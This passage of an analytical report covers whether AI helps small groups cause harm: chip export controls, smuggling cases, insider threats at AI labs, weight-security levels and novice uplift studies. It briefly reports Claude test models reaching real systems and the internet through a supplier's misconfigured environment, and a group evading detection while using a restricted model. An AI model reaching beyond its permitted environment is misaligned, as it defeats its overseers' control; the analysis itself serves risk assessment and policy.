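Some attackers will accept any victim. If an automated tool has a 0.5 percent chance of getting into each organisation it tries, then across 1,000 organisations it would succeed about five times on average, with a more than 99 percent chance of at least one success. A better model would raise the number of victims, but the group succeeds without it. For this kind of attack, access to the best models is no longer a bottleneck, if it ever was one. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations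 already had’* reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began by four routes, including deceptive emails and the misuse of valid accounts, all of which people were using long before they had AI to help.

Someone who wants to disable a particular, well-defended hospital network or power company has a much harder task. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, the open model released in the summer of 2026, reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while leading US models averaged 28.5. Four publicly available closed models completed the whole attack, and the best of them did so in most attempts. The British and American evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

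For targets between those two levels, a group without skilled hackers may succeed with a closed model and fail with an open one. Access is then a bottleneck in the strict sense, and the safeguards on the public service maintain it. The result is already out of date, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor on Moonshot's own test. AISI's simulated networks also have no staff watching for intruders, so success against them doesn't show that even the best models could get past an alert defender.

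Security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that he expects company safeguards to become pointless in the long run as open models get smaller and cheaper, with some running on people's own computers. He thinks murderous doctors are rare partly because the long training that gives people dangerous skills also gives them an ethical code. This adds a reason to Karnofsky's argument that few people have both the skill and the motive to do harm. If Schneier is right, an AI model that provides the skill without the training would give it to more people, including people who never learned the ethical code.

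The lag figures support his view of the direction, since open models reach each level of hacking ability within months. But they don't show that safeguards on closed models are pointless today. A public service that declines the most dangerous requests withholds help from people who can't wait for open models to catch up, can't run a large open model themselves, or need the latest abilities to attack a target with up-to-date defences. These refusals give much less protection to an organisation with a guessable password on an internet-connected machine.

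## Computing power and restricted chips

A group needs far more chips to train its own model than to run an open-weight model it has downloaded. A shortage of chips can therefore rule out training a frontier model while barely slowing inference.

### Why governments can control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large-scale training is hard to miss because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical, so a government can keep them from a buyer, but a trained model can spread as easily as any other file. Officials can also measure compute and check what a company reports. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of production, including designing the chips, making them, and building the machines that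 print the finest circuits. A government can therefore reach most of the supply by regulating them.

These advantages are greatest for large quantities. A purchase of 20,000 chips attracts attention, but a purchase of eight is one of many ordinary sales.

Advanced chips are expensive and difficult to make, like Cronin's closed technologies. But governments kept nuclear weapons closed by not selling them to anyone, while chip companies depend on selling to ordinary businesses. Chip controls therefore have to separate the buyers a government fears from the many others who want the same product.

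### Training and running a model on 27 servers

US prosecutors announced on 1 October 2026 that they had charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, with smuggling servers to China. In one order, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, Lui obtained 27 servers containing Nvidia's H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 per server.

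If each server holds eight chips, the order contained 216 chips at about $35,000 each. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the level of precision common in training. Suppose it averages 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, because chips in a large training run spend time waiting for data and for one another. A day has 86,400 seconds, so together the chips do

216 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ operations a day.

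President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify models that might pose serious risks to national security (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). The newest frontier models have probably used more. At 7.5 × 10²¹ operations a day, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 37 years.

The same assumptions give the time that larger stocks of H100s would need:

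| Chips | Cost at the price in the Lui order | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 216 | $7.6 million | 37 years |
| 750 | $26 million | 11 years |
| 8,500 | $300 million | 11 months |
| 29,000 | $1 billion | 100 days |

These costs exclude the building, electricity, staff and failed experiments that come before a successful run. Aum Shinrikyo, which spent tens of millions of dollars on its weapons, might have been able to afford 750 chips, but it would then have waited eleven years for a model that was out of date long before it was finished. Buying enough chips also does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are a sophisticated engineering challenge, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

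Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Suppose an open-weight model fits on one of the 27 servers and needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Chips usually run a model well below their top speed because they spend much of the time fetching its weights from memory, so suppose they reach only a tenth of the speed assumed for training. One server would then produce about 1,600 tokens a second, or nearly 140 million a day. A group could buy that server for about $280,000 or rent one. All 27 servers could serve hundreds of people at once from the first day, although they would need decades to train such a model.

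Training compute is therefore a bottleneck only for a group that needs a better model than any it can download. Pilz and colleagues write that when a company publishes its model's parameters, other people can avoid the cost of training.

A shortage of inference compute rarely stops a group outright, because the group can use a smaller model or wait longer for results. A plan that needs thousands of copies of a large model running at the same moment is an exception, but most plans can be spread over weeks. The shortage then reduces how much the group can do, much as a shortage of ammunition makes an armed band fight less often.

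### Cheaper training and the moving frontier

The 37-year figure will shrink, because the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

They separate two causes. Chips do more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. If *i* is the money invested, *b* the number of operations it buys and *p* the performance of the finished model, then

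b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h stands for the hardware available at the time and f_a for the algorithms. Both functions improve over the years, so the same *i* gives a higher *p*.

That improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance, so the richest developers move further ahead. Pilz and colleagues adapted both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which used them for models that learn from less data.

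Three of Pilz and colleagues' figures suggest that costs fell at similar rates. Chips for AI doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. The fall from $1,000 to $5 is a halving roughly every six months. For language models, the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 training cost, a halving about every seven months.

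If costs kept falling at that rate, $7.6 million would buy about 37 times as much effective compute after three years. The same budget could then match today's 10²⁶ run in about one year instead of 37. This projection is rough because the underlying figures end in 2022 and two of the three come from image recognition. More recently, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only months, but the companies that train them also invest heavily. The short lag is therefore evidence that capabilities spread quickly among rich developers, not that a small group could train such a model.

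A developer with a billion dollars would also get 37 times as much for its money. Large developers have also been raising their spending, and Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010. A small group's own models will therefore keep improving but fall further behind.

How much it matters to a group that others have better models depends on what the group is trying to do. If it is attacking a defended computer network, the strength of its model relative to the defender's matters a lot. But some tasks have a fixed difficulty. A laboratory procedure doesn't become harder because somebody else has a better model, so a group that needs help with one gains from the access effect however far ahead the leaders are. Pilz and colleagues expect that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers for this sort of reason, with even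 superior models giving little defence.

They also conclude that dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the models of the largest investors. Governments can then watch a few companies and use the time before the abilities spread. This is a good argument for supervising large developers, but how much time governments have depends on whether those developers, or others close behind them, publish their models' weights.

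### Export controls in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, on terms that varied by country, and controlled the export of some models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That December it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue, as Gupta and Reddie describe. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped those sales.

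The latest change is an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, which took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule exempts chips going to companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that the rule requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among approved parties.

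The rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the details may still change.

Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package. The package has passed every year for half a century but had not yet passed in early December. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips one generation beyond the H200 for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,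 2026) links the push partly to a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped to provide restricted chips to China.

Export controls restrict buyers by country, whatever they intend to do with the chips. A small group in France or Ohio doesn't need an American export licence to use a server that is already there, and a few such servers are enough for most of what it might want to do with AI. The controls affect it mainly through the models that others release. Chinese companies have released several of the strongest open-weight models, so rules that slow those companies could also delay what a small group can download. The delay may be short, because the Chinese companies behind Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 trained them on chips that complied with the export rules, according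 to Gupta and Reddie.

### Customer checks at cloud providers

Most people who use advanced chips rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells time on computers in its own data centres. Rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that once a chip is exported the government can't take it back or control its use, whereas a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

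Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers adopt the "know your customer" checks that banks use. Providers would verify the identity of anyone buying more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report customers who matched a profile that the government considered high-risk. American providers had no duty to check identities at the time of the proposal. Egan and Heim recommended setting the threshold by the total number of operations, because providers can calculate this from the chip-hours they already bill for. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

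The November 2026 rule adds a narrower check. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that gives large amounts of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in those countries owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to have known of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

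The threshold is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about eleven years on 750 H100s, so a company would struggle to train a frontier model while staying below the threshold. The 216 chips in the Lui order come to less than a third of the threshold.

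An allowance of 750 chips is very large for a small group running a model, and the rule doesn't depend on how customers plan to use their compute. A group with no owners in an embargoed country would pass the check. Egan and Heim's scheme would also miss such a group, because they designed it for frontier training and left inference to later policy.

A government could lower the threshold to cover people renting a single server, but that would include a great many students, start-ups and hospitals. The provider would learn who each customer was, but not which of them meant harm. A customer's total compute use is a good clue to a frontier training run, which is rare and very large, but a poor clue to misuse of an ordinary model, which may take no more compute than running a customer-service chatbot. Identity checks might still deter some people and help the police after an attack, just as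 records of purchases from laboratory suppliers would have worried Aum Shinrikyo.

### What the smuggling cases show

Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through other countries. In the same announcement, an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* attributes the alleged sale to the Chinese government to the indictment, while The Straits Times mentions only buyers in China. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* reports that Lui's company allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipment companies between January and October 2024. The law presumes Lui innocent.

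The charges over servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro involve even larger sums. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in the Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025. They describe the buyers as customers in China and don't say that any belonged to the state.

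Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the charges against him and Chang have not been proven. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

Prosecutors have also brought smaller cases. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology, and that the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. In the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors accuse three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips for China from a California supplier.

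If the allegations are even roughly right, a few people can move thousands of restricted chips. At the price in the Lui order, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under seven months. The November rule addresses part of the problem, because shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not need licences when Lui allegedly used those routes. Dealers may look for other countries, as armed groups look for new suppliers, but the rule lets the Commerce Department add countries to the list.

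But the smugglers are a poor model for a small group planning an attack. Although there were few of them, they ran or worked for firms that routinely bought servers, and their customers could pay hundreds of millions of dollars. A small group would be in the customer's position, but without the money. The cases show that rich buyers can get large numbers of chips despite export controls, not that a poor buyer could get enough for a frontier training run. The price alone would stop almost all small groups.

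Leaks in export controls matter more to a group that needs only a few chips. Suppose the controls stopped 99 percent of the chips that buyers in a restricted country wanted. A company that wanted 29,000 would get 290 and could not train a frontier model, but a group that needed eight might still get them. Prosecutors also tend to notice large shipments, so smuggling cases are weak evidence of how often small numbers of chips get through. These leaks would be more worrying if small groups had to smuggle chips, but in most countries they can buy or rent them.

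### The objection from small models

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, think that policy based on compute focuses on the wrong thing. They use the name "LLM Mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into training it. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) Their best example is the war in Ukraine, where the Ukrainian military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200 chip. Such models do one job, such as recognising an object in a picture, and fall far below any compute threshold.

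A computing-power threshold can miss a harmful small system and catch a harmless large one. Gupta and Reddie argue that it also gives false reassurance, and that it is easy to renegotiate because nobody has settled what harm it is meant to prevent. They want governments to judge systems by their intended uses and actual capabilities, using regularly updated tests.

One reply is that a small model needs less compute but still needs good data for its particular task, people who can train and test it, and equipment to act on its output. Ukraine's army has state support, drones, soldiers and footage from the front. A group of twenty people with the same model would lack most of that. This reply is weaker where the data and equipment are open technologies in Cronin's sense, as civilian drones are.

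A general model might give some help with planning, writing code, finding suppliers and fixing mistakes, while a specialised one does a single task. In the twenty-step plan described earlier, the general model helps more unless one step is much harder than the rest. A well-equipped group that lacks a single skill may therefore gain most from a small specialised model, and a group that is mediocre at everything may gain most from a large general one.

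Supporters of compute policy claim less than Gupta and Reddie's description suggests. Egan and Heim write that their scheme won't address all AI risks, and Pilz and colleagues argue only that supervising large investors can address the most severe ones for a time. The remaining dispute is how many of the serious risks come from the largest models. Gupta and Reddie are right that limits on compute give little protection against small groups, because a group can download a model instead of training one, even if the model took 10²⁶ operations to train.

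Their remedy, testing models before release, has a similar gap. A government can test a large developer's model because it knows who the developer is and when the training is happening. But someone who privately trains a specialised model on a few chips for an attack won't submit it for testing.

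## Insiders at AI companies and their contractors

A group that can't afford to train a frontier model has to settle for a public service or an open-weight model, unless an insider at an AI company can get it something better.

A model's weights would help an attacker most, because a group that had them could run the model with nobody watching. Training methods, a company's knowledge of how to build models and the data centres that train them, mostly help those with thousands of chips. If stolen methods cut the compute needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations by two-thirds, the 216 chips in the Lui order would still need about 12 years to finish it. But some methods for improving a finished model take far less compute, and a group could apply those to an open-weight model.

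An insider could also let the group use an unreleased model. The group would need almost no computing power of its own, because the company or a supplier runs the model, but it would lose access once somebody noticed. An insider could share company plans, such as release dates and business deals. The group would need no chips to use these, but they would be more useful to a competitor or an investor than to a group planning an attack.

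| What the insider provides | Compute the group needs | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One or a few servers | No |
| Training methods | Thousands of chips for a frontier model | No |
| Use of an unreleased model | Almost none | Yes, once it notices |
| Knowledge of plans | None | No, but it goes out of date |

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and the network cards that connect them. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding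 another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he upheld the theft counts. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. That was more than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

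Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, Hess (2026) reports five sanctioned entities.

Ding took plans for infrastructure rather than model weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which his company proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's "ten-thousand-card" computing platform. Such plans are valuable to a company that can buy ten thousand chips but almost worthless to a small group with only a few.

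His lawyers argued that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. They also said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Their point was that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. The jury disagreed, but if the figure is right, any of those people could have taken many of the same files.

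Google locked Ding out of its network in late 2023, about a year and a half after he began copying, when it learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in China. In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If the first description is fair, a more careful thief might have gone unnoticed for longer.

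### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

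He has pleaded not guilty. In mid-November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But on 23 November they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Dozens came from conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of those may have involved trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Prosecutors also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government.

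The next day a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" for now, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). If the allegations are true, he collected mostly information about plans, which a rival company or a foreign government could use. A small group might learn from it when a model was coming and what it could do, but it wouldn't have the model.

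### The forum that used Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they were interested in finding unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that person's work access helped the others get in. The story comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an anonymous source and documents, and no court has examined it. SiliconANGLE adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account.

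The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes a group that had used the model regularly for two weeks by the time the story came out, reportedly for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected its own systems.

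The harmless use is only partly reassuring. SiliconANGLE reports that the group avoided offensive tasks to escape detection, so its members apparently thought someone would notice an attack, though nobody seems to have noticed the websites. A group with worse intentions would have had to choose between misusing the model and keeping its access.

### Why one contractor was enough

Of these three cases, only the Mythos one gave a small group the use of a restricted model, through one person at a supplier. Ding had far more valuable access, but he seems to have wanted to start a business, and his documents would have been little use without a data centre.

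The forum's insider was already a member, so it also avoided the risk of approaching someone who would report it. Groups that form around an interest in AI are more likely to include someone who works with AI companies than militant cells are to include a nuclear engineer.

The number of people with access matters too. David Lindner, a security officer whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Suppose 50 partner organisations each give access to 80 people, and each person has one chance in 10,000 of sharing it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is

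1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

With 200 organisations of the same size, roughly the number after Anthropic's later invitations, the chance of a leak rises to about 80 percent. The headcounts and odds are invented, and most leaks would go to a curious friend rather than to someone planning an attack. But the chance rises quickly as organisations are added, even if nearly everyone is trustworthy.

### RAND's security levels

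Labs and researchers often use a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, to describe how well a company protects its model weights. The scale rates a company by the strongest attackers its defences would probably stop. For each kind of attacker, the report roughly estimates the people, time and money behind one operation.

| Security level | Attackers the lab can probably stop | Rough size of one operation |
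|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

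Level 3 matters most for small groups, since few could mount a larger operation than those it covers. Aum Shinrikyo spent more than the budget in the fourth row, but attackers in that row also have experienced staff and a state's tools, whereas Aum struggled to find even a suitable biologist.

The scale measures only protection against theft of the weights. A lab at level 4 could still lose control of who uses its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, without any weights leaving its computers. The scale also does not cover a company's own leaders, who can direct its models without stealing anything.

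### Why insiders are hard to stop

Insiders already have the access that an outside hacker would have to break in to get, because their jobs require it. Researchers who train and test a model need to work with it every day, so controls that slow down a thief also slow them down. Managers at a company racing its rivals have a reason to keep such controls light.

Hiring checks catch only some insider threats. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that someone might get a job there under a false identity, or that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jungco quotes a report that AI labs commonly use outside contractors for work such as model testing. Contractors are harder to guard against because a company can vet and monitor its own staff but has to trust a supplier to do the same.

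Weights are in one respect easier to protect than documents, because they are much larger. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the file is about a terabyte. Ding's 2,000 pages, at 3,000 characters a page, come to about six megabytes of text, so the weights would be more than 100,000 times as large. If a company let only ten gigabytes a day leave the computers holding its weights, a thief would need a hundred days to copy them out, and the company would have a good chance of noticing. Such a limit would not stop employees from passing on what they know.

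In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard that limits outgoing data in this way and requires two people to authorise access to the weights, much like the two-person rule at nuclear sites. The standard mainly targeted non-state attackers and did not cover sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Level 3 is the first that covers insiders.

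The companies' 2026 statements are harder to place on the scale. OpenAI said after the arrest that its security programme is designed to protect against insiders, criminals and states, but this describes the programme's aim, not how well it works. Anthropic's warning to investors isn't strong evidence of poor security, since companies selling shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong.

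Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits a failure of operational security after Claude models being tested without some safeguards got into real computer systems. In three of the incidents, a supplier's badly configured test environment had let the models reach the internet. No insider was to blame, but it was the second time in a few months that a problem had started in a supplier's systems.

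None of these statements gives a RAND level. A company has a good reason not to publish a low one, because thieves would then know where to try. Outsiders therefore have little way of checking whether a lab could stop a determined employee.

### What a small group would gain

Small groups probably won't benefit often from insiders at AI companies. The companies are large and watch their staff, and a group that obtained stolen model weights would still need the hardware and skill to use them.

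A larger company has more colleagues who may notice something odd, but it also has more people with access, so size helps the defenders less than it seems to. Monitoring has been slow. Google took about a year and a half to catch Ding. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, but if prosecutors are right, Alfozan had been recording for weeks by then. The prospect of arrest will still deter most employees, who have well-paid careers to lose, but arrest helps much less once the weights are gone because it does not bring them back.

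Hardware is a modest obstacle. If the stolen model were large enough to need four servers like those in the Lui order, buying them would cost about $1.1 million. Most small groups could not afford that, but Aum easily could have, and a group could rent the servers for much less.

The skill needed to run a stolen model is probably a bigger problem. Developers of open-weight models usually publish instructions and software for running them, while a company's private model may depend on code that the company doesn't release. An insider with access to the weights might be able to supply that code too, but then the group would need ongoing help, not just one delivery.

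Unlike in nuclear theft, insider help at an AI company is usually one route among several and not a bottleneck, mainly because a group can often wait some months for an open-weight model to catch up. For most plans, so short a lead isn't worth the risk of approaching an insider. Insider help is closer to a bottleneck for a group that wants to attack a well-defended target with abilities no open model has yet. It would also matter more if companies held back their best models for longer or stopped publishing weights.

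An insider could also do harm without intending to help any particular group. If someone posted the weights of a restricted model online, out of principle or for attention, any group with enough hardware could run it, and defenders would lose the time that the restriction gave them to prepare.

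## Whether AI removes the older limits on small groups

The case that AI ends the older limits on small groups rests on three premises:

1. Small groups failed mainly because they were short of skill and people.
2. AI can supply both.
3. The limits that remain are too weak to stop a group that has skill and people.

If all three hold, past failures are weak evidence about future attempts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a version of the argument about skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his warning that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thinks there may be many such people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

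The first premise fits some failures well. Aum's biologists lacked hands-on skill, Guevara had rifles but no local recruits, and John Brown captured an armoury but only a handful of people joined the fight. It fits others badly. Al-Qaeda, for example, had money and followers but never got nuclear material, which good advice cannot replace.

The premise also doesn't distinguish between the work a group needs from people and the silence it needs from them. AI may do some of the work, but it can't make a farmer keep quiet about a group's camp. However, a group that needs fewer helpers also has fewer people who might talk.

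### Novices with and without a model

Four recent studies compare people who had AI models with people who did not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, gave novices eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of simulated attacks on computer systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) set biology problems that people could solve at a computer, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a comparison of written laboratory plans.

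| Study | Participants | Models | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Up to August 2025 | 5.2 percent finished the core laboratory tasks, against 6.6 percent with the internet alone |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, from novices to technical users | 2025 | Mostly no significant gain in completing attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | 2025 | 4.16 times more accurate than with the internet alone |
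| UK AISI | Non-experts | No later than October 2025 | 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with the internet alone |

Models helped a great deal with questions and plans, but much less when people had to carry something out. The written results are also less dramatic than they look. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the last figure, 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the difference. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 percent of the model group, or 2.7 times the share.

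Zhang and colleagues' study was also not fully randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with and without models. Even so, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models often did even better working alone, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

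The laboratory trial was closer to what a real group would have to do. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Each worked alone in a stocked laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with as many attempts as they liked and no teacher. The researchers gave 77 of them AI models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 only the internet. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group finished all three core tasks.

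Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the model group and 12 percent of the others to finish. In reflections published by METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, one of the trial's organisers reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

### What the laboratory trial can and can't rule out

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36 percent of the time. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of finishing all three tasks is a product of three chances, so one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

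The individual steps are more informative because more people completed them. The model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a decrease) to 2.62.

The same gain of 1.4, applied at each step of the twenty-step plan, multiplied the odds more than 800 times, but the gains in the trial did not seem to compound this way. Three tasks with a gain of 1.42 each would give a combined gain of about 2.9 if the gains were independent, but the estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32. Both estimates are uncertain, so this is weak evidence against compounding, but it does suggest caution about raising an average gain at single tasks to the twentieth power.

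The trial also left out some of the hardest parts. Participants didn't have to find materials, equip a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. A real group would have to do all of this, so it would be less likely to finish than a participant, with or without a model. But it could also have several members and several years to work.

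### Bad hands or bad advice

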